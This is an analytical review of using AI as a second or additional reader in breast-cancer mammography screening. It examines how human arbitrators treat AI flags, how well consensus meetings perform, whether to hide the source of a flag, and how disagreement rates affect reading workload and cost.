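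This leaves 48 women for whom the AI had pointed to a real cancer that the arbitrators dismissed. If the arbitrators had accepted those flags and changed nothing else, sensitivity in the AI arm would have risen from 49.2% to about 56%. But they couldn't know which flags to accept, and accepting all of the AI's flags would have added 2,307 false alarms, or about 48 for each of these cancers. In the study of 99,013 mammograms, second human readers added about one-seventh as many false alarms per extra cancer.

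Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why arbitrators rejected correct flags. One is the clutter of wrongly placed boxes, which averaged 1.27 per case in the 93 cases, compared with 0.52 for all cancer cases. Another is the previous mammogram, which the arbitrators could see and the AI doesn't use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI arm. An abnormality that looks the same as it did three years earlier is usually harmless, so the arbitrators may have dismissed a slow-growing cancer because it hadn't changed. That would be a sensible use of the previous mammogram, even though it led to the wrong answer in these cases.

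The arbitrators also had very little basis for judging the AI's flags, because they saw its boxes but not the scores behind them. A box just above the threshold looked the same as one far above it. Warren and colleagues propose showing a confidence value for each box and the type of abnormality detected, and training the AI on earlier mammograms. They also raise the option of recalling women with the AI's most confident flags without arbitration. This would prevent arbitrators from dismissing those cases, but it would help only if the cancers they dismissed were among the AI's most confident flags, and the results don't show whether they were.

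Better software alone may not stop people from overruling correct marks. In a British study of older detection software that Hackney and colleagues review, single readers missed 12 cancers. The software correctly marked nine of them, but the readers overruled seven of those marks. That software put about 1.59 false marks on each case, which gave readers good reason to ignore it. Google's AI puts 0.12 on each, yet people still cleared most of the cancers it flagged that were diagnosed later, partly because cancer is rare.

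The study also differed from clinical practice. The pairs' decisions affected nobody's care, and only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. For a quarter of the women at one centre, the copied notes gave the original readers' opinions without locations, although excluding such cases didn't change the main result. The AI was trained on few images from Siemens machines. On 35 cancers imaged with those machines, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human arm's, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. Several of the study's authors work for Google, but a public research body funded it.

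### Adding the AI after two human readers

An AI can also be an additional reader. The two human readers work as usual, and the AI then checks the mammograms of women they have decided not to recall. Another person reviews the ones it flags. This adds human work, but every woman still gets two human readings.

Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe how four Hungarian clinics introduced the Mia system in this way. In a pilot at one site, one senior radiologist reviewed the AI's flags. In an extended pilot at all four sites, three radiologists separately reviewed every flag, and one of them made the final decision after seeing all three opinions. In routine use, each flag went to one of the three, who decided alone. The extra reviewers saw the areas the AI had marked.

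| Stage | Women screened | Flagged only by the AI | Recalled after review | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First pilot | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 |
| Extended pilot | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 |
| Routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 |

The first pilot took place at the same site as the extended pilot and within its dates, so only the other two rows should be added. Those two rows total 25,065 women, 2,210 flags, 70 recalls and 24 cancers. The reviewers dismissed 97% of the flags and made about two false-positive recalls for each cancer they found.

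The Aberdeen evaluation used Mia in the same way, and the extra review found 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in both Aberdeen and Hungary. Reviewers had to look at 122 flags per cancer found in Aberdeen and 92 in Hungary. Ng and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold for Hungary, which reduced the number of flags from 2,210 to 731 and still found 21 of the 24 cancers.

These cancers seem worth finding, since 15 of the 18 with known type were invasive and 8 of the 17 with a recorded size measured 10 mm or less. But the clinics found fewer of them in routine use, 0.7 per 1,000 compared with 1.4 in the extended pilot. They had raised the threshold after the pilot to reduce the reviewers' work, which may account for some of the fall. Human readers were also finding more cancers on their own by then, 14.9 per 1,000 compared with 13.8.

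AI can improve cancer detection as an additional reader even where it did not as a replacement. In London, the AI replaced a person who would have found some cancers herself, so its flags first had to make up for those. In Hungary, the AI was added to the human readers, so every cancer that the reviewers accepted from it was a gain. The Hungarian reviewers recalled women for only 3% of the flags, so they may have dismissed many correct ones. Ng and colleagues published ten months after the last screens, too soon to count later cancers among the women the reviewers had cleared. They also had no comparison group in which a third person reread randomly chosen cleared cases. A random reread would probably find far fewer cancers than a review of the AI's flags, but some of the gain must come from having another person look.

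In the early pilots, clinics told women their results were normal before the additional review had finished, and then had to call some of them back. In routine use, the clinics waited for the review before giving anyone their results.

Later prospective evidence also suggests that people who settle disputes treat AI flags cautiously. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Karin Dembrower of Sweden's Karolinska Institute and her colleagues reported in March 2025 that women flagged by AI in a large European trial were less likely to be recalled than women flagged by radiologists. They said this may have reduced the number of cancers found.

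### What a consensus meeting adds

A consensus meeting costs more than a single third reader, so it should lead to better decisions to justify the expense. Hackney and colleagues found that some of the literature assumes a panel will miss fewer cancers, but they found no evidence for this and no study that directly compared the accuracy of a third reader and a panel.

The best records of meetings come from Ireland. *Arbitration and Consenus in a National Breast Screening Program* (Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues, 2007) covers 128,569 screens at one centre between 2000 and 2005. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and the centre discussed the 1,351 on which they disagreed. A later review by Nuala Healy and colleagues covers 187,333 screens at a Dublin centre between 2010 and 2014, after the change from film to digital images. The other two audits in the table are short reports in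 the meeting abstracts of the British Society of Breast Radiology. Robinson and Johnston (2024) cover a Northern Irish screening unit, and Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues (2023) cover a hospital unit in Bath for women with symptoms.

| Meetings | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers among the recalled | Later cancers among the others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ireland, 2000–2005 | 1,351 | 617 (46%) | 72 | 9 |
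| Ireland, 2010–2014 | 2,565 | 40% | 108 | up to 20 |
| Northern Ireland, 2021–2022 | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 | not reported |
| Bath, 2020–2022 | 395 | 212 (54%) | 51 | not reported |

The "up to 20" is the sum of eight cancers that appeared between screening rounds and 12 that doctors later found at the original site, both figures from Radiology Business. Some cancers may be counted in both. On these numbers, the Irish meetings recognised 72 of 81 disputed cancers in the first period (89%) and at least 108 of 128 in the second (84%).

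Single arbitrators seem to do about as well as groups. In one Italian programme that Hackney and colleagues review, Ciatto and colleagues estimated that single arbitrators recognised 86% of disputed cancers, though the study followed up fewer than half of the women who were sent home. In another, a radiologist with more than 30 years' experience recognised five of six. A Dutch panel of three, which decided only the disputes that the original readers could not settle, recognised 20 of 23. These programmes differ in what they count as a dispute and how long they follow women, so the comparison could miss a real difference of several percentage points, but there is no sign of a large advantage for groups.

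The Bath audit may make the unit's consensus meeting look more successful than it was. The unit discusses every proposed recall, including those on which both readers agree, and it sent 183 of the 395 women home. Frost and colleagues conclude that the meeting cut recalls by 46%. They don't report whether any of the 183 later turned out to have cancer, so the audit measures the meeting's benefit but not its possible harm. Seven of the 51 cancers had been flagged by only one reader, which is evidence for having two readers but not for settling their disagreements in a group.

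Shaw and colleagues found that recalling all 1,351 women would have detected nine more cancers and caused 725 more false alarms. The Irish meeting therefore avoided about 81 false alarms for each cancer it missed, a much better ratio than the Dutch arbitrator's, which would have avoided 16 for each cancer lost. However, the Irish figure relies on cancers that surfaced later, while the Dutch one relies on tests that every woman whose case was disputed received straight away. The ratio also depends on which cases reach the meeting, because readers who recall women on weak suspicion create many disputes that are easy to dismiss.

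### How a group reaches its answer

The invented set can illustrate what a meeting could add if its members judged separately. Suppose each member, like the tie-breaker in the earlier example, would flag 15 of the 20 disputed people with the disease and clear 720 of the 900 without it, and that the members' errors are independent.

| Who settles the 920 disputes | Diseased people flagged | Healthy people flagged |
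|---|---:|---:|
| One person | 85 | 275 |
| Three people, majority decides | 87 | 189 |
| Three people, one vote is enough to flag | 90 | 534 |
| Three people who all follow the most senior | 85 | 275 |

A majority of three does better than one person on both measures, but the voting rule matters more than the number of people. The Dutch panel recalled a woman if any of its three members wanted to. In the invented set, that rule finds about three more diseased people than a majority vote but adds 345 false alarms. The real gain from a majority would be smaller if members tend to make the same errors.

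In the last row, two of the three people add nothing. Hackney and colleagues cite research showing that one reader can dominate a discussion and that members may change their judgment to match what they believe the others want to hear. Finnish researchers who studied groups of readers kept them from discussing disputed cases so that nobody could overrule anybody else. The person who speaks first probably has a similar influence. In English screening, second readers were somewhat more likely to recall a woman when they could see that the first reader had done so, even though the influence came from a written decision, with no senior colleague in the room.

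The simplest protection, as in the first reading, is for each member to record an answer before anyone speaks. The meeting then discusses the cases on which the answers differ. The Dutch panel worked partly this way, since its members didn't know one another's decisions. Recording the answers would also let a programme compare the result of the discussion with what a simple majority would have decided. None of the audits here reports individual votes, and Warren and colleagues report only the pairs' joint decisions, so these sources can't show whether one member usually prevailed.

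Voting without discussion would lose information too. One member may remember that a patient had surgery on that side, or notice a distortion that the others overlooked, and in a vote that fact counts no more than a guess. Discussion can also change answers without new facts, as it may have done with about a third of the grant texts that Koomullil's readers reopened, and such a count doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements. Hackney and colleagues mention that readers also learn from one another's cases, which could justify a regular meeting even if a single arbitrator is just as accurate.

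Routine use in Hungary hints that extra opinions may help. When three radiologists reviewed every AI flag and one decided based on all three opinions, 13 of the 22 women they recalled had cancer, compared with 11 of 48 when each radiologist worked alone. This evidence is weak because the threshold had also changed, and because a single radiologist in the first pilot had recalled six women, all of whom had cancer.

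Somebody in the group also needs to defend a flag before the group dismisses it. Norwegian meetings could not dismiss a case that a reader had scored 3 or more unless that reader agreed. The rule protects a junior reader who has found something from being overruled by a confident senior colleague, though a stubborn reader can use it to force unnecessary recalls. It has no direct equivalent when the flag comes from an AI, because nobody in the room made the judgment or can explain it. A programme could instead ask one member to argue for the AI's flag, starting from the place it marked and the previous mammogram. No study here tried this, but it would at least make the group examine the marked area before clearing the woman.

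## Arbitrators who know which flag came from the AI

An arbitrator who knows that an AI made a mark may weigh it differently than if a colleague had made it. The largest body of evidence comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI made by the Korean company Lunit read each mammogram separately. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists, not necessarily the original two, discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's outline of each suspicious area and its score.

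*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reported that one radiologist plus the AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and led to 4% fewer recalls. In a later analysis of 54,991 women, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) sorted the discussed cases by the source of the flag.

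| Who flagged the case | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 discussed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28.3 |

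The five groups add up to 5,489 discussed cases, matching the abstract, although AuntMinnie reports 5,480. The recalls add up to 1,353, while the abstract gives 1,348.

The later analysis has 590 fewer women and 34 fewer cancers than the main report. Judging by the totals, about 60% of those 590 women were recalled after discussion, so many of them probably had a lump or another symptom. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, since a lump is a reason to recall a woman whatever the readers thought of her mammogram.

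### Were the discussions biased against the AI?

The discussions led to recall three times as often when one radiologist had flagged a woman as when only the AI had. Yet cancer was more than six times as common among the women recalled on the AI's flag. The obvious interpretation is that the radiologists mistrusted the AI, as suggested by the titles of Grimm's (2025) editorial accompanying the analysis, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, and a Radiology Business article, *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Dembrower and colleagues also suspect that radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, but they allow that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

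Some of the difference in yield comes from cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the yield of invasive cancer was 13% after AI-only flags and 3.07% after flags by one radiologist. That is still a fourfold difference, but only about 11 of the 19 cancers flagged by the AI alone were invasive, compared with eight of the nine flagged by one radiologist.

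A low recall rate may be correct. Recalling all 1,886 women whom only the AI flagged would have caused about 98 false alarms for each cancer the discussions are known to have found in that group, or fewer if they missed any cancers. The evidence against these flags was also stronger than the evidence against a single radiologist's flag, because two radiologists had cleared each woman, rather than one radiologist and the AI. In the main report, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing this made the arbitrators more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. No two rows of the table differ only in the source of the flag, so the trial can't separate mistrust of the AI from reasonable trust in two colleagues.

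The high yield is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because it is an average over all the women recalled. The test of bias is the marginal yield, the chance of cancer in the next woman the discussion would have recalled if it had been slightly less strict. Economists who study police searches call this the problem of infra-marginality. The two invented scenarios below have the same numbers of recalls and cancers found as the trial.

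| Women whom only the AI flagged | Same standard as for radiologists' flags | Stricter standard for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 86, of whom 19 have cancer | 86, of whom 19 have cancer |
| Dismissed, with a doubtful image | None | 200, of whom 10 have cancer |
| Dismissed, with a plainly harmless image | 1,800, of whom 2 have cancer | 1,600, of whom 2 have cancer |

In the "same standard" scenario, the AI's flags are a few strong suspicions and many marks that any radiologist can dismiss at a glance. The arbitrators recall the women with strong suspicions and miss almost no cancers. In the stricter scenario, they dismiss 200 AI-flagged women who each have a 5% chance of cancer, although they recall women with a 3% chance when a radiologist has flagged them. Both scenarios would produce the same table in the trial.

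Averages are more informative about the radiologists' flags. If a discussion recalls the most suspicious cases first, the last woman it recalls can't be more likely to have cancer than the average recalled woman. The discussions recalled 623 women whom one or two radiologists had flagged and the AI had cleared, and 18 of them had cancer. On that assumption, the last women recalled in this group had at most about a 3% chance of having cancer. The group accounts for 605 of the 1,118 false alarms in the table. That is 34 false alarms for each cancer found, about five times the rate for second readers in the study of 99,013 mammograms. The recalled women had further tests, so this result doesn't depend on what happened to the women who were sent home. It suggests a different criticism from the one in the headlines, that the discussions could have given more weight to the AI when it cleared a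 case.

### What happened when another clinic recalled more

A programme that was less strict about AI-only flags offers one estimate of the marginal yield. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a different AI, Transpara, to double reading of 15,356 women in Germany. Two readers and a programme director discussed every flag and could see the AI's result. Subtracting the double-reading figures from the totals gives the cases that only the AI flagged.

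| | Stockholm | Germany |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged only by the AI | 1,886 | 861 |
| Recalled | 86 (4.6%) | 149 (17.3%) |
| Cancers found | 19 | 10 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 22 | 6.7 |
| Cancers per 1,000 flags | 10.1 | 11.6 |

The German meeting recalled nearly four times as large a share of these women, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. At the German rates, the Stockholm discussions would have recalled about 240 more women and found about three more cancers. That is a small gain for so many extra recalls, and it fits the scenario in which most of the dismissed flags were harmless. But the German rate is based on only ten cancers. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could have given Stockholm anything from no extra cancers to about 20. The two programmes also used different software and thresholds and screened different populations.

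In Germany, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing type. Lehnen and colleagues mention the worry that some such tumours would never have harmed the woman. If so, counting cancers overstates the harm done when an arbitrator dismisses an AI's flag.

### Following up the women who were not recalled

Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for cancers that a reader had flagged and the discussion had dismissed. This would fill in the missing rows of the scenarios above. Finding many more cancers among the AI's dismissed flags than among the radiologists' would be good evidence that the discussions had been too strict with the AI.

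Women whose flags are dismissed normally develop somewhat more cancer than women nobody flagged. In the Norwegian programme described in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, which used no AI, 117 of 30,242 women whose flags a meeting had dismissed developed cancer before the next round. That is 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women both readers had cleared. The rate was also about 3.5 per 1,000 among women who were recalled, tested and found healthy. Most of the excess therefore seems to arise because women with suspicious-looking mammograms are at higher risk, rather than because the meetings made mistakes.

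At the Norwegian rate, a cancer would appear between screening rounds after about seven of the 1,800 dismissed AI flags in Stockholm and about six of the 1,595 dismissed flags raised by one radiologist. Even if the AI's number were twice as high, the difference could easily be chance. Including cancers found at the next round would give several times as many cases and make a real difference much easier to detect.

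A cancer that appears later doesn't prove the discussion was wrong to dismiss the flag, because the AI may have marked something else, as it had in 36 of the 84 overruled London cases with a known tumour location. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 cancers that appeared after a normal screen. The AI had given ten of those screens an intermediate or elevated score, but it had marked the eventual cancer in only three.

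The tumour may also have been invisible to people. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women whose cancers had appeared between screening rounds and found visible signs in only 37. An AI can still give such images a high score. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI gave its highest score to 17 of 46 images from before an interval cancer, and radiologists who knew about the cancer still considered four of those 17 truly normal.

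A follow-up study should report how many of the later cancers were at the marked spot, and how many of those a radiologist can see in hindsight. Radiologists might have caught the visible ones with a better discussion. For cancers at the marked spot that people can't see, the question is whether to recall a woman based on the AI flag alone. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), van Winkel and colleagues think longer follow-up could show that some AI flags first counted as false alarms were clinically relevant.

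Follow-up can show that the discussions undervalued the AI's flags, but not why. Radiologists might have dismissed the same marks if they had believed a colleague drew them. Finding out requires an experiment that varies what the arbitrator knows about a mark's source.

### An experiment that hid the source

Sossavi and colleagues came close to this, although their second readers judged every case instead of only disputes. Each of the four second readers saw a random half of the 220 women's cases with the AI's marks and the other half with marks by one of five radiologists. A separate random draw decided whether the second reader learned who had made the marks. The second readers had read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and usual mistakes.

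When second readers knew that the AI had read first, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. Sossavi and colleagues also compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, and found that the odds of a correct final answer were about twice as high if the AI had read first, mainly because the second readers removed its false marks. They deleted 63% of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Some of their apparent vigilance towards the AI may therefore be due to it making errors that are easier to recognise.

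The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a human first reader had marked. They knew the source of the mark in seven of the 13 cases and didn't know it in the other six. The tumours were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Their faintness, or the false marks around them, explains the dismissals better than bias against the AI label does, although 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the label.

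In this experiment, telling people that a mark came from an AI helped them reject its errors and had no visible effect on how often they rejected its correct answers. It probably helped because the AI made many errors. Its specificity was well below that of the human readers, and the final decisions were less accurate when the AI was the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), despite the extra corrections. With a more accurate AI, the same scepticism would do more harm. The second readers did not have earlier mammograms to consult, and 39% of the women had cancer, so a screening arbitrator might react differently.

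### Hiding the source

The most direct remedy for bias is to stop telling arbitrators where a flag came from. How much information they lose depends on how well the source predicts disease. In the invented set, 2.0% of the people flagged only by the AI are diseased, compared with 2.4% of those flagged only by the human, so an arbitrator who doesn't know the source loses almost no information.

In Stockholm, an arbitrator who didn't know which readers had flagged a case would lose a lot of information when two of the three had flagged it. At least 9.7% of the women had cancer if the AI and one radiologist had flagged the case, compared with at least 1.4% if the two radiologists alone had. If the arbitrator knew only that two readers had flagged it, she would see a single group with a known cancer rate of 5.6%. Hiding the source would protect the AI's flags from prejudice, but it would also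 hide whether the AI was one of the two readers, and a flag from the AI and a radiologist was much stronger evidence of cancer than a flag from two radiologists alone.

The source is also hard to hide because the AI's marks appear on the image. In Stockholm, they were outlines with numbers attached. In London, arbitrators received a colleague's notes and the AI's boxes. Sossavi and colleagues removed the visual difference by redrawing all the marks as identical boxes, but this discards the exact outline and the score, which an arbitrator could have used.

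Even if all marks are drawn as identical boxes, arbitrators may be able to tell from a box's location whether the AI drew it. Of the 420 areas the AI marked in that study, 33 were large, harmless calcium deposits and 23 contained nothing that two radiologists could identify as abnormal. An arbitrator who sees such marks every week will learn that people rarely make them. Arbitrators can also recognize a human reader from a remark, such as one about a previous operation. A clinic could ban remarks, but they may contain the fact that settles the case. To check whether the concealment works, it could ask arbitrators to guess the source of a sample of marks, half from the AI and half from people. If they are right much more than half the time, they can still tell the sources apart.

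A clinic can instead tell the arbitrator that the AI and a radiologist disagree, without revealing which of them flagged the woman or showing any marks. This prevents the arbitrator from siding with a colleague out of habit. The main drawback, as when a tie-breaker reads without marks, is that she isn't told where the suspected cancer is. In Stockholm, all 19 cancers that only the AI flagged were at the spot it had marked. Showing her the marks after she records her own answer gives her the location, but by then she has an answer to defend.

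### Showing the region and the AI's confidence

People who think arbitrators undervalue the AI often propose showing them more of its output, but this is not enough to make them accept its flags. In the Stockholm trial, arbitrators already had the outline and score for each area during their discussions, and they still dismissed 95% of the AI-only flags. Without a comparison group, the trial can't show whether they would have accepted even fewer if they hadn't had this information.

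The score may not have meant much to the arbitrators. AuntMinnie reproduces mammograms from two women whom only the AI had flagged and whom the arbitrators recalled after discussion. One had a score of 73 and a 9 mm invasive cancer that had reached a lymph node. The other had a score of 54, just above the threshold of 53.4, and a 6 mm invasive cancer. These scores are not probabilities. An arbitrator could do more with a statement such as "of the last 400 cases with a similar score that both radiologists cleared, four had cancer".

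To provide this, a clinic has to collect outcomes for each range of scores. With only 19 known cancers among 1,886 flags, five equal ranges would contain about four cancers each, so the estimates would be rough for years. They would also depend on past discussions, since a cancer dismissed in discussion would be counted as harmless until it was diagnosed.

How a clinic presents the region and the score may also matter. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, found that the form of an explanation changes physicians' performance and their trust. A clinic that adds outlines or scores should therefore check that arbitrators accept more of the AI's correct flags without accepting more of its wrong ones.

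### Test cases and feedback

A clinic can measure bias directly with seeded cases, which are old mammograms with known outcomes mixed into the arbitrators' normal work. The clinic shows the same marked mammogram to several arbitrators and tells a random half that an AI made the mark and the other half that a colleague did. Any systematic difference in recall between the two groups comes from the label.

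If the label caused a gap as large as 4.6% versus 14.2%, about 140 readings under each label would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The real number would be somewhat higher because each arbitrator reads many cases. Detecting a gap between 4.6% and 6% would take about 4,000 readings under each label. The clinic also has to keep test decisions out of real patients' records and get the arbitrators' consent to false labels. If too many of the seeded cases are cancers, arbitrators may start recalling more real patients.

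Outcome feedback takes less work, since the clinic only has to tell arbitrators how their cases turned out. But while an arbitrator learns within weeks whether a woman she recalled had cancer, she may wait two or three years to learn that a woman she dismissed did. In the meantime, she hears about the false alarms the AI's flags caused but not the cancers she missed, which could make her more sceptical of the AI than its record justifies. By the time the missing results arrive, the vendor may have replaced the software.

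A programme could shorten the wait by inviting some of the dismissed women back early. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* ends with a similar suggestion, that women dismissed at a meeting may benefit from personalised follow-up. Inviting the 200 with the highest AI scores would come close to measuring the marginal yield. If those were the 200 doubtful cases in the scenario with the stricter standard, further tests would find about ten cancers, and in the other scenario they would probably find none. The drawback is that up to 200 women would go through extra tests and worry after arbitrators had already judged them healthy.

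## How the disagreement rate drives cost

When an AI replaces the second reader, a clinic saves one human reading per case but has more disputes to settle. Whether the total workload falls depends on how many more disputes there are and how long each one takes.

### Reading time per case

It is easiest to count in single reads, so that one person reading one case takes 1. Let *d* be the share of cases on which the human and the AI disagree, *h* the share on which two humans disagree, and *k* the staff time it takes to arbitrate one dispute. If only disputes go to arbitration, the time per case is:

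one human and an AI: 1 + *dk*

two humans: 2 + *hk*

The AI therefore saves reading time as long as

*d* < *h* + 1/*k*

If two humans disagree on 4% of cases and an arbitration takes as long as five reads, replacing one human with an AI saves reading time as long as the remaining human and the AI disagree on less than 4% + 20% = 24% of cases. The invented human and AI disagree on 9.2%, so their 10,000 cases take 10,000 × (1 + 0.092 × 5) = 14,600 reads. Two humans who disagree on 4% would need 22,000. The AI therefore saves 34% of the reading time, compared with 50% if no cases needed arbitration.

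The limit falls quickly as arbitration gets slower. It is 14% if an arbitration takes as long as ten reads and 9% if it takes as long as 20. In the 20-read case, the invented AI would take slightly more staff time than a second human.

Some cases still need two human readers because the AI can't process them. If *u* is the share of such cases, and humans disagree on them as often as on the others, the time per case is

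(1 − *u*)(1 + *dk*) + *u*(2 + *hk*)

This multiplies the saving by 1 − *u* but doesn't move the break-even point. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI could not process 8.7% of the women's images. At that rate, the hypothetical total rises from 14,600 reads to about 15,240, and the saving falls from 34% to 31%.

### How long an arbitration takes

The figure of five reads comes from an older British study. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study an arbitration read took 132 seconds on average, compared with 25 for a radiologist's single read.

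Norwegian records show a similar result. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, consensus or arbitration took a mean of 132 seconds (median 115), compared with 41 seconds (median 25) for a single read. The ratio is 3.2 for the means and 4.6 for the medians. Means are better for budgeting, because total time is the mean multiplied by the number of cases, but they depend on which long readings are treated as interruptions. The Norwegian researchers dropped readings longer than ten minutes, which lowered the mean for a single read from 48 seconds to 41.

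These times are also ambiguous when people arbitrate together. If two people each spend 132 seconds on a case, arbitration takes as much staff time as about ten reads instead of five, and the saving in the invented set falls from 34% to 20%.

Other reviews are much quicker. In Aberdeen, where an extra human reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, de Vries and colleagues found that about 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. The reviewers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms. Because most reviews were short, the 1,345 flags added only about 6% to the reading workload, compared with the 31% they would have added at five reads each.

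*k* probably isn't the same for every kind of dispute. Many of the disputes an AI creates may be over false flags that an arbitrator can dismiss quickly, while a dispute between two radiologists more often involves something suspicious-looking. If so, using one value of *k* for both makes the AI look more expensive than it is. A clinic can avoid this by timing its arbitrations separately for each kind of dispute.

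### Measured disagreement rates

The largest count comes from *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), which used 275,900 mammograms from seven sites in Britain and Hungary. When they combined the first reader's recorded decision with that of Mia, the system later tested in Aberdeen, the arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. They estimated a saving of 44.8% if an arbitration takes as long as one read and 30.0% if it takes as long as four, and the formula gives the same figures.

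The table compares this with the other studies. The last column applies the formula with *k* = 5.

| Study | Cases and design | Two humans | Human and AI | Reading time saved |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharma and colleagues | 275,900 mammograms, simulated from records | 3.3% | 12.3% | 25% |
| Warren and colleagues, centre that arbitrates disputes only | 23,019 women, new arbitrations | 3.9% | 9.4% | 33% |
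| Warren and colleagues, centre that also arbitrates joint recalls | 22,583 women, new arbitrations | 11.3% | 13.8% | 34% |
| Kelly and colleagues | About 125,000 women at five services, simulated from records | 6.2% | 9.9% | 32% |
| Baek and colleagues, macular degeneration | 6,678 retinal photographs, stored readings | 5.7–10.3% | 6.8–11.2% | 32–47% |
| Baek and colleagues, diabetic eye disease | 6,857 retinal photographs, stored readings | 0.9–1.7% | 1.8–2.3% | 45–48% |
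| Baek and colleagues, blocked retinal veins | 6,881 retinal photographs, stored readings | 0.2–0.3% | 7.3% | 32% |

If a centre also arbitrates joint recalls, *d* and *h* must be the shares of cases sent to arbitration, which are larger than the disagreement rates. Two of the five services in the study by Kelly and colleagues arbitrate joint recalls, so the study's combined rates mix the two practices.

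Baek and colleagues report a saving of 46% to 49%, counting each arbitration as one ordinary read, which is reasonable when the arbitrator looks at a single photograph of an eye. If each arbitration took as much work as five reads, the saving for blocked veins would drop to 32%, because nearly all the disputes about that disease come from the AI.

The AI's false flags explain much of the difference in savings between sites. Counting each arbitration as four reads, Sharma and colleagues estimate a saving of 24.0% in Leeds and 38.2% in Hungary. The AI wrongly flagged 10.8% of healthy women in Leeds and 3.9% in Hungary.

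The disagreement rates between human readers may also be low because the second reader could see the first reader's opinion at every site Sharma and colleagues studied. Some of the extra disputes with the AI may therefore also have arisen between two independent human readers.

In the studies covered by the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, when an AI replaced the second reader, the change in the number of arbitrations ranged from a 21% fall in the Stockholm trial to a 305% rise in a study by Marinovich and colleagues. In the Marinovich study, arbitrations rose by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 5% of cases to 20%. The AI would still save 11% of the reading time if each arbitration took as long as five reads, but it would save nothing if each took as long as seven. A stricter threshold in the same study kept the rise to about five points.

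### The savings reported in London

Warren and colleagues report reading-time savings of 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five reads, but their counts give a different result.

| | Disputes only: two humans | Disputes only: human and AI | Joint recalls too: two humans | Joint recalls too: human and AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screen reads | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
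| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Total, with arbitrations at five reads | 50,493 | 33,809 | 57,956 | 38,208 |
| Saving from these totals | | 33% | | 34% |
| Saving reported | | 36% | | 44% |

The paper doesn't give the calculation behind its percentages, but they match exactly if the reads saved are divided by the two human readers' screen reads alone, leaving out the time taken to arbitrate their disputes. At the first centre, the AI saves 50,493 − 33,809 = 16,684 reads, which is 36% of the 46,038 screen reads but 33% of the 50,493 total that includes arbitration. The omission matters more at the second centre, which arbitrates many more cases.

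The reported percentages also appear to leave out the women whose images the AI could not process, although the paper mentions them just before the figures. If two people read those women's mammograms, and the mammograms go to arbitration as often as the rest, the savings are about 30% and 31%. The companion study by Kelly and colleagues uses the same AI and the same five reads, but it counts the human readers' arbitrations and the images the AI can't process. Its total falls from 288,616 reads to 195,983, a 32.1% reduction, which is close to the corrected London figures.

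At the centre that arbitrates only disputes, the AI stops saving time once an arbitration takes as long as about 18 reads. At the other centre, the limit is about 40 reads, because it was already arbitrating most of the cases that the AI would add.

### Senior staff and queues

An hour of arbitration may be more expensive than an hour of ordinary reading. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers read screens but not arbitrate. If an arbitrator's time is *w* times as expensive as a first reader's, the AI saves money only while

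*d* < *h* + 1/(*kw*)

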